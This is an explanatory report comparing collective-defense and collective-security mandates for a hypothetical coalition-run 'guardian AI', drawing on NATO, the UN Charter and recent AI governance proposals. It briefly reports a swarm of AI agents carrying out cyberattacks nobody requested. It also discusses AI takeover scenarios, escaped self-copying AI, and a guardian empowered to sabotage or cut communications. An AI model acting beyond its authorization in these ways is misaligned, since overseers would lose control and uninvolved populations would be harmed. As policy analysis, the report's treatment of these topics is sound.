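# Collective Defense or Collective Security: Whom Should a Coalition's Guardian AI Protect?

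## What is the difference between collective defense and collective security?

In a collective defense arrangement, states promise to help each other against attack from outside. The best-known example is the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), the alliance that the United States, Canada and ten European states founded in 1949. In a collective security arrangement, all participants promise to act against any aggressor, including one of themselves. The League of Nations, created after the First World War, and the United Nations, created after the Second, were meant to work this way, though neither has done so reliably.

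A coalition of states that built a guardian AI would face the same choice. A guardian AI is a hypothetical, very powerful AI whose only job is to prevent catastrophes such as war, engineered pandemics or dangerous rival AI. The coalition's members would own and direct it jointly, and they would have to agree on its mandate, a written statement of whom it protects, from what, where and by what means.

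Collective defense and collective security require different things of a guardian AI when a coalition member attacks a state outside the coalition. Under collective defense, the guardian has a members-only mandate and no duty to act, because nobody has attacked a member. If the victim then strikes back at the attacker's territory, the coalition may even expect the guardian to defend the state that began the war, unless the mandate makes an exception for aggressors. Under collective security, the guardian has a global mandate to prevent catastrophe anywhere, whoever the attacker or victim is. It would have to stop the attack, and so restrain one of the states that give it orders. A similar case arose in 1956, when Britain and France, both NATO members, joined Israel in attacking Egypt, which was not a member. NATO's treaty gave the other allies no duty to defend Egypt, but as UN members they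 had joined a system meant to stop such attacks.

No guardian AI exists, but the idea is about 25 years old. In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, described a "sysop scenario", in which a superintelligence runs underneath the inhabited world like a computer's operating system and keeps people from harming one another against their will. In 2012 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI nanny", a system somewhat smarter than humans, with wide powers of surveillance, that would hold back dangerous technologies until people understood them better. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, and later the "vulnerable world" hypothesis, that some future invention could make mass destruction so easy that only very strong policing and global governance would prevent it. All three mostly had humanity as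 a whole in mind, so they had less reason to ask whom a guardian should protect if it belongs to only some states. Scholars of alliances have been working on that question for much longer.

### An outside enemy or any aggressor

Political scientists gave the distinction its standard form around 1962, when Arnold Wolfers published "Collective Defense versus Collective Security" and Inis Claude analyzed collective security in *Power and International Relations*. For Wolfers, states that organize collective defense have in mind an opponent outside the group, whereas collective security commits them to act against any aggressor, including friends and allies. Claude explained that collective security therefore requires a government to be ready to defend any victim against any attacker, without knowing in advance who either will be. Since any state might be the attacker, membership has to be as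 close to universal as possible.

In a survey of American alliances that drew on Wolfers, Cottrell and Harrison (1968) classed the Rio Pact, the mutual-assistance treaty of the American republics, as collective security. They remarked that some of its Latin American signatories might admit, if they were candid, that the country they feared most was the United States. Fearing a fellow member most would be absurd in an alliance, but it is a good reason to join a collective security arrangement. The international lawyer Yoram Dinstein (2012) calls a collective security treaty "introverted", because it is meant to deal with an aggressor among its own parties, and a collective self-defense treaty "extroverted".

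Kissinger, in *Diplomacy*, distinguishes collective defense from collective security by whether the members know their adversary, since an alliance presumes a specific one and collective security names none. That test fails in some cases. Lagon, in *The Illusions of Collective Security*, points to the 1948 Treaty of Brussels, in which Britain, France and the Benelux countries prepared for an attack from either the Soviet Union or a revived Germany without settling on one. Lagon calls this "unspecified collective defense". The enemy is not yet identified but is still outside the group, and Lagon holds that the difference between an inside and an outside aggressor is greater than the difference between a known and an unknown one.

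Lagon's test is better for a guardian AI. A coalition could hardly know in advance whether the next engineered pathogen would come from a rival government or a criminal group, so almost any guardian would have to prepare for unidentified enemies. Under Kissinger's test, nearly all guardians would therefore count as instruments of collective security, including one that did nothing while a member state invaded its neighbor.

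Ordinary usage blurs the distinction between collective defense and collective security. The article *Collective Security* (1954) noted that people had recently begun applying "collective security", a term for the League of Nations' system, to NATO and other defense pacts. Cottrell and Harrison report that Wolfers thought the label made such pacts easier to justify to a public that disliked alliances. When Lagon asked the political scientist Michael Mandelbaum whether the term could cover preparations against threats from outside an alliance, Mandelbaum dismissed the question as a semantic quibble.

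The slogan "an attack on one is an attack on all" adds to the confusion because people use it for both arrangements. In an alliance, "all" means all the allies, while in collective security it means everybody. Even specialists confuse the two. The Collective Security Treaty Organization, which joins Russia to several other former Soviet republics, is named for collective security but promises collective defense. *Military Alliances Versus Collective Security* (Müllerson, 2017) placed it nearer to collective security, partly on the grounds that it had no mutual-defense clause like NATO's, but Article 4 of its founding treaty treats aggression against one member as aggression against all of them.

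### Threats, risks and who belongs

Security institutions can be classified by whether the enemy they guard against is inside or outside the group. In 1999, the American political scientists Celeste Wallander and Robert Keohane also classified them by whether they deal with threats or risks. A state faces a threat, in their sense, when another state has the means to harm it and, as far as its leaders can tell, the intention. It faces a risk when no state has both but it could still come to harm. Their main example of a risk is the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so that governments with purely defensive aims can frighten each other into an arms race. Combining the two distinctions gives four types of security institution.

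| | Facing threats | Facing risks |
|---|---|---|
| **Inclusive** (takes in the states that might cause trouble) | Collective security, as in the League of Nations and the UN | Diplomatic conferences and "security management institutions", such as the Concert of Europe |
| **Exclusive** (leaves some of them out) | Alliances and looser alignments, such as NATO | Coalitions for operations outside the members' own area |

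Wallander and Keohane expected exclusive institutions to do better against threats and inclusive ones to do better against risks. A group that leaves out the likely attacker can pool its forces and show resolve, while an aggressor inside the group can use the common rules to delay or veto action. The drawback of exclusion is that allies share much less information with the states they are most likely to fight than with one another, and ignorance about intentions is most damaging in those relationships. Wallander and Keohane supported this argument with historical examples from the Napoleonic Wars onward but did not claim to have tested it.

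If they are right, a guardian that protects only members would suit a world with an identifiable enemy, but it would aggravate the fears of states that had meant no harm. A powerful AI in a rival's hands is an especially clear example of a security dilemma.

Real institutions often fit both categories. Duffield, in *International Security Institutions*, notes that an alliance is also a collective security system if it obliges members to defend one another against a fellow member. Müllerson, a sharp critic of NATO, thinks the two functions make "strange bed-fellows" and that alliances generally undermine collective security. Wallander and Keohane are less concerned about combining them, and see NATO's experience in managing mistrust among its own allies as one reason it could take on new tasks after the Soviet Union collapsed.

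Duffield also distinguishes contingent rules, which cover what states should do if some event occurs, from operative rules, which govern what they do every day, like the limits in an arms control agreement. Alliances and collective security systems both rest on contingent rules. Their promises work best when the prospect of a joint response deters the attacker, so that nobody has to keep them. A guardian AI would also have daily work, so a coalition writing its mandate would need to decide which laboratories, networks and armies it may watch before anything has happened. A promise of help after an attack gives no guidance on that.

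### The two model treaties

Anyone writing a guardian's mandate would probably start from two existing texts. In Article 5 of NATO's *The North Atlantic Treaty* (1949), the parties agree to consider an armed attack on one or more of them in Europe or North America an attack on them all. Each will then assist by taking "such action as it deems necessary", which may include armed force. Each ally must therefore assist but can decide how, so one could send divisions and another field hospitals, and both could say they had kept the promise.

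Cottrell and Harrison observed that many older alliances specified the exact nature and number of the forces each party owed. They counted the weaker commitment to assist among the main differences between postwar alliances and earlier ones. This weaker commitment still has consequences. Rubin (2026), writing on the ethics of alliances, says that since Donald Trump returned to the presidency in early 2025, European members have again faced the question of how far they can count on the United States.

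Article 6 covers attacks on members' territory in Europe or North America, on Turkey, on members' islands in the North Atlantic north of the Tropic of Cancer, and on their forces, ships and aircraft in and around those areas. When Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, the attack was too far south to qualify. The covered area can also shrink. It originally included French Algeria, but in 1963 NATO's council noted that those clauses had lapsed as of July 1962. The article doesn't specify where the allies may respond to an attack. A guardian's area of action, the territory and networks in which it may act, could likewise be much wider than the territory it protects.

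Under Article 10, the members may invite another European state to join if they all agree. No state has a right to join, and a single ally can block an applicant.

The treaty also limits how its members may treat states outside the alliance. In Article 1, the allies agree to settle their disputes peacefully and to refrain from force inconsistent with the purposes of the UN, so a member that attacked an outsider would be breaking its word to its own allies. But Article 1 provides for no joint response to a violation, and Article 5 covers only attacks on the parties. If a members-only guardian had a similar mandate, the coalition's members would promise not to attack outsiders, but no one would enforce that promise.

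Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with enforcement, has a different trigger for action. Under Article 39, the Security Council determines whether there is "any threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression". This can be anywhere in the world, and the victim need not be a UN member. If the Council judges that economic sanctions and similar measures have failed or would fail, it may use air, sea or land forces under Article 42.

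The UN Security Council has no forces of its own. In Article 43 of the UN Charter, all members undertake to supply them under special agreements to be negotiated "as soon as possible", but no state has ever concluded one. In practice, the Council authorizes willing states to act.

The difference between the two triggers would matter a good deal for an AI whose job is prevention. Suppose a government is preparing an engineered pandemic but has released nothing. Because there has been no armed attack, NATO's members have promised one another only to consult, under Article 4. The Security Council could call the same preparations a threat to the peace and act at once. But nothing compels the Council to find a threat where one exists, and Kissinger complained that collective security, by leaving so much to interpretation, puts a premium on "the mood of the moment".

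Under the UN Charter and the North Atlantic Treaty, collective defense is a temporary measure until collective security takes effect. Article 51 of the Charter preserves the right of states to defend themselves and each other against armed attack until the Security Council has taken the necessary measures, and requires them to report their actions to the Council. NATO's founders cited that article in Article 5 of their own treaty and promised to stop once the Council had restored peace. Because the Council has so often failed to act, NATO's members have relied on the alliance instead.

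### Who gives the orders and who gets the protection

In an ordinary alliance, the states that make the decisions are also the ones protected. For a guardian AI, the two roles need separate names. The controller gives the AI orders, and the beneficiary is the one whose safety it serves. In NATO, the roles largely coincide because the allies decide by consensus and have promised to defend one another. Most of the world's states are not members, but every state with a guarantee also has a say in decisions.

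The UN, by contrast, has 193 members, nearly every state on earth, but its Charter gives power over enforcement to a Security Council that now has fifteen seats. A decision to use force needs nine votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. The other 188 members are subject to the Council's protection and enforcement but have no veto over either. The equivalent for a guardian AI is partial control, in which only some of the states it protects or acts upon help direct it.

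Protection under someone else's command is much older than the UN. *Collective Security*, by Tsagourias and White, traces the subject back to ancient Greece, where some associations of cities were directed against an outside enemy and others kept the peace among their own members. In the Delian League, Athens was the controller and the member cities were the beneficiaries. Athens guaranteed their freedom, commanded the common forces and enforced the rules, but it also destroyed cities that disobeyed.

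A guardian that a few states ran under a global mandate would not fit properly into any category of Wallander and Keohane's grid, because its control would be as exclusive as an alliance's while its protection was as inclusive as the UN's. It would also separate control from protection more than the UN does. Kenya has no veto, but its government accepted the Charter when it joined, votes in the General Assembly, and held one of the Security Council's ten elected seats in 2021 and 2022. A state with no vote over the guardian might have accepted no such agreement and have no seat to run for.

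## Which mandate do current proposals for coalition-run AI imply?

Plans for coalition-run AI tend to aim at protecting all of humanity while leaving a handful of states in charge, or in one case only two. Others chiefly serve the states that join. None of the plans proposes a guardian AI under that name, and several involve no shared AI system at all, only rules about who may build what. The classification by whom they would protect and who would control them is this report's own, and some of the plans' designers might object to it.

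### Protection for everyone, control for a few

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the Oxford research organization Forethought, sketches the plan closest in structure to a jointly owned guardian. The plan is for an intergovernmental body called "Intelsat for AGI", after the consortium that began building a global satellite communications network in the 1960s. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. Forethought calls the plan a work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

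The organization would aim to build advanced AI that serves everyone in the world and to stop "destructive or destabilising applications" of it. It would have nine founding members. Five of them (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are essential to making advanced chips. The United States would hold a majority of the votes. China could buy a stake and join later, but Forethought assumes the United States wouldn't accept it as a founder. Taiwan would not be a founder either, despite its chip industry, because leaving it out makes Chinese participation more likely.

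Members would pay for very large training runs, hire one or more companies to carry them out, and agree not to train frontier models on their own. The draft treaty limits unapproved training to 10²⁷ computing operations. Half the data centers would be in the United States, and every founding government would have access to a switch that could shut them down. The project would eventually build superintelligence, and Forethought wants it to have a monopoly, at least for a while, so that it can slow down at dangerous moments without a rival overtaking it. The treaty would be provisional, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

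The draft treaty names humanity as its beneficiary and would forbid making the AI loyal to any single country or person, which suggests a global mandate, but its other provisions are more modest. They prevent catastrophe mainly by keeping the most powerful AI out of other hands and by ensuring that the project's own models can't help anyone build weapons such as biological ones. States that gave up frontier training would get a share of the benefits and some assurances, while the rest would lose access to AI-related trade. If two non-members went to war, the project would have no duty to use its AI to stop them.

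It might have the power to do so anyway. In a companion note, *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) argue that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government without anyone planning it. Whoever builds AGI has to decide what rules it will follow. The obvious arrangement is to let the project's board decide whenever the rules are unclear or need changing, which gives the board control of the AI and the systems it builds. If AGI then leads quickly to superintelligence, the project may get so far ahead that nobody outside can restrain it. MacAskill and Hadshar imagine it automating nearly the whole economy, raising an army, disarming other powers without bloodshed and preventing anyone else from building superintelligence. The project could still decide for itself whether to give power back, for instance by releasing its models.

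MacAskill and Hadshar present the project's domination of the world as a possibility to take seriously, not as a forecast. It depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and how well the project can manage without outside help. Other states might also force their way into the project by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips. A multinational project would be harder to pressure this way, since it could include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer powerful adversaries outside. Sharing the project among several governments therefore makes it more likely to dominate the world, although MacAskill and Hadshar favor sharing as a protection against dictatorship.

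Their case for sharing includes a calculation. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the leader of a democracy would try to turn the project into an autocracy. If four such leaders all had to agree, the chance would fall to 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent. This assumes the leaders act independently, which they may not if the same crisis or political movement affects them all. It also assumes that all four must agree, but if one country holds most of the votes, its leader may be able to make some decisions alone.

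MacAskill and Hadshar prefer a coalition of democracies to a worldwide democracy, partly because the United States would be unlikely to give up so much power. They also think most of the gain in moral diversity comes from moving away from a single ruler. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, while including the rest of humanity adds only one or two more. If their argument about world government is right, though, the written mandate could matter less than it seems, because excluded states would live with the project's decisions whether or not its treaty named them as beneficiaries.

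The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, wants to stop everyone from building such a system until it is safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty for a worldwide halt that might last for decades. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which is a thousandth of Forethought's limit and less than the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Clusters more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in monitored facilities.

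The parties would also restrict some AI research. The draft cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, after five years a training run at the limit would produce as capable a model as one 243 times larger would today, so a cap on computation alone would soon become ineffective.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members and others added as needed. Neither of the two could make policy without the other's consent. A technical body under a director-general would track chips, inspect facilities and propose changes to the limits. These provisions are much more detailed than Article 5 or Chapter VII, and most are what Duffield calls operative rules, which govern daily conduct.

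The treaty would also try to stop non-signatories from building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pact between the two countries without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years. Parties would therefore deny AI chips to non-parties and would have to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to prevent superintelligence there. Those measures begin with export controls, diplomacy and sanctions, and could escalate to disrupting a project by other means. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, by comparison, has not stopped India, Pakistan and Israel from building nuclear weapons outside it, or North Korea from doing so after leaving. MIRI's draft treats one superintelligence built by a non-signatory as comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange.

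This plan comes closer to a global mandate than any other current plan. The draft cites the safety of "all life on Earth" to justify its restrictions, and the ban applies first to the two countries in charge, which do most of the frontier work. But the plan covers only one kind of catastrophe. A conventional invasion would not trigger it, and neither would a pandemic engineered with the AI models the treaty leaves in use.

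The treaty might also outlaw a guardian AI. It defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A system strong enough to stop wars and suppress rival AI anywhere in the world could well fit that definition, even if it were ordered only to keep the peace. A coalition that signed MIRI's treaty would instead use inspectors, customs officers and intelligence agencies to do part of a guardian's job.

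The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Coalition* (2025), an essay that accompanies the draft, compares the plan to a wartime coalition. Athens and Sparta fought together against Persia, the Western Allies fought alongside the Soviet Union, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to resist Japan. If superintelligence is at least as serious a threat as the Nazis were, the essay argues, the United States and China could put aside their rivalry too. It contrasts such coalitions, which exist to defeat an enemy, with NATO, a mutual defense pact meant to deter an attack. Because some companies and governments may want superintelligence too badly for any threat to deter them, the coalition has to make building it impossible.

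The essay concedes that this enemy is not external in the way a hostile state is, but suggests that one can picture a "country of geniuses in a data center" as a foreign power. The comparison still isn't quite right, because most frontier AI development takes place in the United States and China, so the coalition would be policing its own leading members. By Lagon's test of whether the potential aggressor is inside or outside the group, the treaty is much more like collective security than a wartime coalition.

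The comparison also gives reason to doubt that the plan could last long enough. The essay acknowledges that coalitions survive only as long as the threat does. China's two sides, for example, returned to their civil war once Japan had lost. By the essay's own dates, none of its seven examples lasted more than ten years, and the halt might have to last several times that.

### Coalitions for their own members

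Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has proposed something closer to an alliance. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called on democracies to form a global coalition to build AI according to their common values. Its members would "defend each other with AI and from adversaries' AI". They would jointly ensure that they had enough cyberdefenses, drones and computing power for classified work, and would share intelligence collected with AI's help. They would also trade chips and chip-making equipment freely among themselves while denying them to adversaries.

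Amodei thinks the stakes are very high for states outside the coalition, because a nation three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Under the plan, the coalition would nevertheless protect its members and owe nothing to an outsider under attack. Outsiders would still get some benefits, since cooperation against terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons would make almost everyone safer.

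The coalition would have no single guardian AI to direct. Each state would keep full authority over its own affairs and, presumably, its own AI systems. The coalition would have at least one rule for its own members, that they reject AI-powered repression at home, but Amodei sets out no procedure for dealing with a member that breaks it.

The coalition would start with ideologically similar democracies and admit others as they met its standards. NATO also admits new members, but Amodei wants to keep making membership more attractive and staying out less attractive, and hopes that the whole world will eventually join. If it did, the mandate would have to change, because an alliance that includes everyone has no outside enemy. It would need either to give up mutual defense or to start protecting members from one another, as a collective security system does.

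Later that month, Amodei took a version of the idea to the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led coalition to shape international rules and standards for AI at a closed-door lunch with President Trump and other leaders. Canada supported the proposal. Sam Altman of OpenAI called instead for an international forum for testing AI, and the meeting produced no binding commitments. Setting standards is also a much smaller undertaking than mutual defense, and states could agree on standards without making any commitment to defend one another.

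The US State Department had already launched Pax Silica in December 2025. This partnership with Japan, South Korea, Britain and other countries aims to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers. It is the only arrangement discussed here that governments have put in place. It isn't a coalition of democracies, since Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026. Its members share a place in the supply chain but have not promised to defend one another. Pax Silica could supply a members-only guardian with hardware, but it has no mandate to protect anyone from attack.

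By September Amodei was also arguing for cooperation with authoritarian states. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out three steps for slowing the advance of AI so that safety work could keep up. AI companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law prevented such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as this was possible and they could verify compliance. The steps need not happen strictly in order.

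Two developments, neither caused by a hostile government, had persuaded Amodei that slowing down was necessary. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for.

In November, Amodei summarized the last step in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) as American coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Amodei also welcomed an incident-reporting hotline that the White House had agreed on with Beijing. On this view, China belongs outside the coalition that competes for power but inside the arrangement that prevents accidents. This division fits Wallander and Keohane's expectation that exclusive institutions would work better against threats and inclusive ones against risks. It may be hard to maintain, because Amodei would be asking China to accept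 inspections from states trying to keep advanced chips away from it.

Countries other than the United States and China have their own reasons to band together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by Oxford's AI governance institute, addresses "bridge powers", states with considerable talent, data and computing power but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. By the blueprint's figures, the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. If bridge powers buy American or Chinese AI, the supplier could copy their data or cut off their access, but if they do without it, they fall behind economically and militarily.

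The remedy would be a partnership that has a few core research sites, shares costs among its members and guarantees them access to the models they build. Its precedents include the European particle physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus. The blueprint's stated purpose is to safeguard the sovereignty, values, economies and national security of the participating states. The hope is that others would also benefit, but members clearly come first.

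Many of the likely members are allies of the United States, yet they would be protecting themselves from American power, among other things. In this they resemble the Latin American signatories of the Rio Pact, who may have feared their largest partner most. But the bridge powers would leave the United States out, which makes their partnership extroverted in Dinstein's sense.

It is doubtful whether such a partnership could build a guardian. The blueprint puts AI computing power in October 2025 at the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100 chips in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the rest of the G7 combined. Abecassis and colleagues reply that clever design can make up for some of the gap, and that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure slightly overstates the bridge powers' strength, since it includes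 researchers who were born elsewhere but work in the United States. The partnership could still be worth having if it stayed somewhat behind the frontier, because its members would have more bargaining power and less to fear from a supplier, but a guardian weaker than the AI systems it had to restrain would be much less useful.

### Proposals without a coalition in charge

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the blueprint's 29 authors, had earlier proposed a plan closer in purpose to a guardian. *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs* describes a "plan B" in case regulation fails to stop dangerous AI. Nonprofit laboratories in several countries would work together to defend democracy and human rights and to protect people against rogue autonomous AIs. They would be independent of governments but under strong rules with an international and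 democratic mandate. Bengio preferred a network to a single laboratory so that no one failure would be fatal and no one group would gain too much economic, political or military power.

This plan separates the controller from the coalition more completely than the other plans do. States would help set the rules but wouldn't give the orders. It is less clear whom the plan is meant to protect. Defending humanity against a rogue AI is a global mandate that almost any government could accept. But some governments are themselves a danger to democracy, and they would have reason to see a network that defends it as an opponent.

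Bengio has since advised governments to form something more like an alliance. Hemmadi (2025) reported in *The Logic* that Bengio said in October 2025 that Canada must join with like-minded democracies to build and regulate AI or face domination by the United States, China and their technology companies.

The British government is aiming for broader participation and weaker commitments. In September 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a global agreement on AI, presenting the country as an honest broker (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On November 30 the government named the plan the "Manchester Compact" and gave it four principles. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists them: that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers are open about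 risks and quick to report incidents, that independent experts can check their work, and that AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia and India, so the Compact would bring together states that might cause the trouble. In Wallander and Keohane's grid, it belongs with the diplomatic conferences. It would protect everyone by making AI safer, but it has no shared AI, no trigger and so far no means of enforcement. Chatham House warned in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) that Britain needs both the United States and China on board.

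The Compact would still matter to anyone designing a guardian. Its first principle requires that people be able to step in when an AI goes wrong, and this would apply to a guardian too. Under partial control, only some of the states the guardian protects could step in.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Whom it would protect | Who would control it | Nearest mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI (January 2026) | Humanity in its aims, with extra benefits for members | Nine founding states and later investors, with a US majority | Global in aim, but with no duty to defend outsiders |
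| MIRI's draft treaty (November 2025) | Everyone, against superintelligence only | The United States and China at first | Global, for one kind of catastrophe |
| Amodei's coalition of democracies (June 2026) | Its members | Each member state, in coordination | Members-only, with the hope of universal membership |
| Pax Silica (December 2025) | Members' supply chains | Participating governments, led by the United States | None, though it favors members |
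| Bridge-power partnership (November 2025) | Its members | Participating middle-sized powers | Members-only |
| Bengio's network of laboratories | Humanity and democracy | Independent nonprofits under international rules | Global, but partisan where it defends democracy |
| Manchester Compact (November 2026) | Everyone, through safer AI | No shared AI to control; governments would agree on principles | Global in aim, with no power to act |

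## What would each mandate have the guardian do, and would a members-only limit hold?

Current proposals mostly cover whom the guardian would protect and who would be in charge. A mandate would have to settle six things: whom the guardian protects, what triggers action, where it may act, what means it may use, who decides, and whose consent it needs. A members-only limit settles only the first, so for some dangers the guardian would still act in as many places as it would under a global mandate.

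### The six terms of a mandate

NATO's *North Atlantic Treaty* and the United Nations Charter offer a model for each term.

| Term | Members-only mandate, modeled on NATO's treaty | Global mandate, modeled on the UN Charter |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the guardian protects | Coalition members | All states, including excluded ones |
| What triggers action | An armed attack on a member | Any threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression |
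| Where it may act | Unstated; the treaty limits where the attack must fall, but not the response | Anywhere |
| What means it may use | Whatever each member thinks necessary, including force | Provisional demands, then sanctions and severed communications, then force |
| Who decides | Coalition members, by consensus | The coalition, in place of the Security Council |
| Whose consent it needs | The attacked member's, but not that of the state where the guardian acts | Nobody's in the particular case; UN members agreed in advance to carry out the Council's decisions |

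Some of these terms would work differently for an AI. Article 41 of the Charter lists cutting off a country's rail, postal, telegraph and radio links among the measures short of armed force. In 1945 that was slow and required many governments to cooperate. A guardian might cut off a country's communications by itself within minutes, and the country's hospitals and banks could stop working. A coalition that copied the Charter's order of escalation would treat this as one of the milder options.

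The coalition would also have to make most of its decisions earlier, when it wrote the trigger. Article 9 of NATO's treaty creates a council that can meet promptly, and Article 11 lets each ally carry out the treaty through its own constitutional processes, which may include a vote in parliament. A guardian facing a fast cyberattack couldn't wait for the council or parliaments to act.

Article 2(7) of the Charter keeps the UN out of matters that are essentially domestic, but makes an exception for enforcement under Chapter VII. Article 2(6) requires the UN to ensure that non-members follow its principles as far as is necessary for peace. A laboratory or data center is therefore not beyond the Security Council's reach just because the state where it stands withholds consent. NATO claims no such authority over non-members. Its members rely on the right of self-defense, and a members-only guardian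 acting outside their territory would have to rely on it too.

### Three cases

Suppose a laboratory in an excluded state is engineering a virus that would spread as easily as influenza and kill far more of the people it infected. The guardian detects suspicious orders for DNA and equipment, but nobody has released anything.

Under a global mandate, the coalition could declare the work a threat to the peace. The guardian would warn the host government and ask it to close the laboratory. If the government refused, or was running the laboratory itself, the guardian could block the laboratory's supplies, then sabotage its equipment, and as a last resort help members' armed forces destroy the site.

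A members-only mandate copied from Article 5 would have the guardian wait, because nobody has attacked a member. It could advise members to stockpile masks and start designing a vaccine. But if someone released the virus, travelers might carry it into member states before doctors recognized the first cases. A coalition that built a guardian to prevent engineered pandemics would hardly accept a trigger that worked only after one had begun, so it would probably let the guardian act against any preparation that could end in an outbreak among members. The guardian would then warn, block, sabotage and destroy in the same order as under a global mandate.

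The two guardians might still differ in how careful they were. If bombing the laboratory could spread the virus through the surrounding city, a global guardian would have to count the city's residents among the people it protects. A members-only guardian would have no such duty under its mandate, although the laws of war would oblige the members to weigh harm to civilians. A members-only guardian might choose a quick strike over a slower operation that was safer for the residents.

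In the second case, an excluded state begins training an AI that its engineers may be unable to control. If the AI escaped, it could copy itself onto computers in other countries, including member states. Under both mandates, the guardian would find the project, ask the government to pause it and admit inspectors, and disable the data center if nothing else worked.

Even finding such a project would require the coalition to look far beyond its own borders. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, examined a proposal to fit AI chips with tamper-resistant processors that could prove or restrict what the chips do. They expect most real policy goals to require some assurance that all relevant actors worldwide are following the rules. A hidden stock of ordinary chips would undermine that assurance, though it wouldn't matter if the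 only aim were to stop particular actors from misusing particular machines. Stealing a powerful model might require tampering with only one device. Aarne and Petrie calculate that inspecting one in every thousand finished devices would give a 63 percent chance of finding at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. A coalition that cared only about its own safety would therefore still want inspectors in other countries' chip plants.

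Both mandates require the same action here because an uncontrolled AI endangers everyone. They might require different actions if the AI were reliable and obedient but gave the excluded state a military advantage. A members-only guardian would have reason to stop that AI, but a global guardian could justify stopping it only with an objection that applied equally to the members' own AI programs.

The third case is a conventional war between two excluded states, in which one invades the other over a border province. A members-only guardian could help members evacuate their citizens and protect their ships, but it would owe the victim nothing. A global guardian would have to identify the aggressor and demand that it withdraw. If the aggressor didn't withdraw, the guardian would have to stop it, perhaps by disabling its command systems or fuel supplies. Such a war could be deadly even without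 exotic weapons. The border war between Ethiopia and Eritrea from 1998 to 2000 killed tens of thousands of people.

A foreign war can still give coalition members a reason to intervene. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* (D'Alessandra, 2026) describes how the fighting closed important air and sea routes and drove up energy prices within weeks. Iran's retaliation reached countries that had taken no part in the war, some as far away as Azerbaijan and Cyprus. Members harmed in these ways might well order their guardian to step in, but they would mainly want the disruption to end. The quickest way to end it might be to help the stronger side win, even if that side had started the war. A global mandate would instead require the guardian to oppose the aggressor.

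If both countries at war had nuclear weapons, the two mandates would again require mostly the same actions. Climate modelers led by Lili Xia estimated in 2022 that smoke from a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could ruin enough harvests to starve more than two billion people, most of them in other countries. Both guardians would try to prevent a nuclear launch, but only the global guardian would also have to stop the invasion.

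### When protecting members means acting everywhere

The pathogen and AI cases suggest an argument that applies to any danger that can reach coalition members wherever it begins. If members can't reliably keep such a danger out, the guardian has to stop it at the source, which could be in any country. A members-only mandate would therefore still let the guardian act anywhere against such dangers, though only to protect members.

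The argument depends on whether members can keep the danger out, so it matters whether the danger can multiply. If a defense stops 99 percent of 300 missiles, the damage is limited to what the remaining three can do. Border controls that stop 99 percent of 300 infected travelers also let three through, but if each infected person infects three others and nobody intervenes, the tenth round of transmission will add about 177,000 infections. An escaped AI that can copy itself is more like the infection than the missiles, and could spread much faster.

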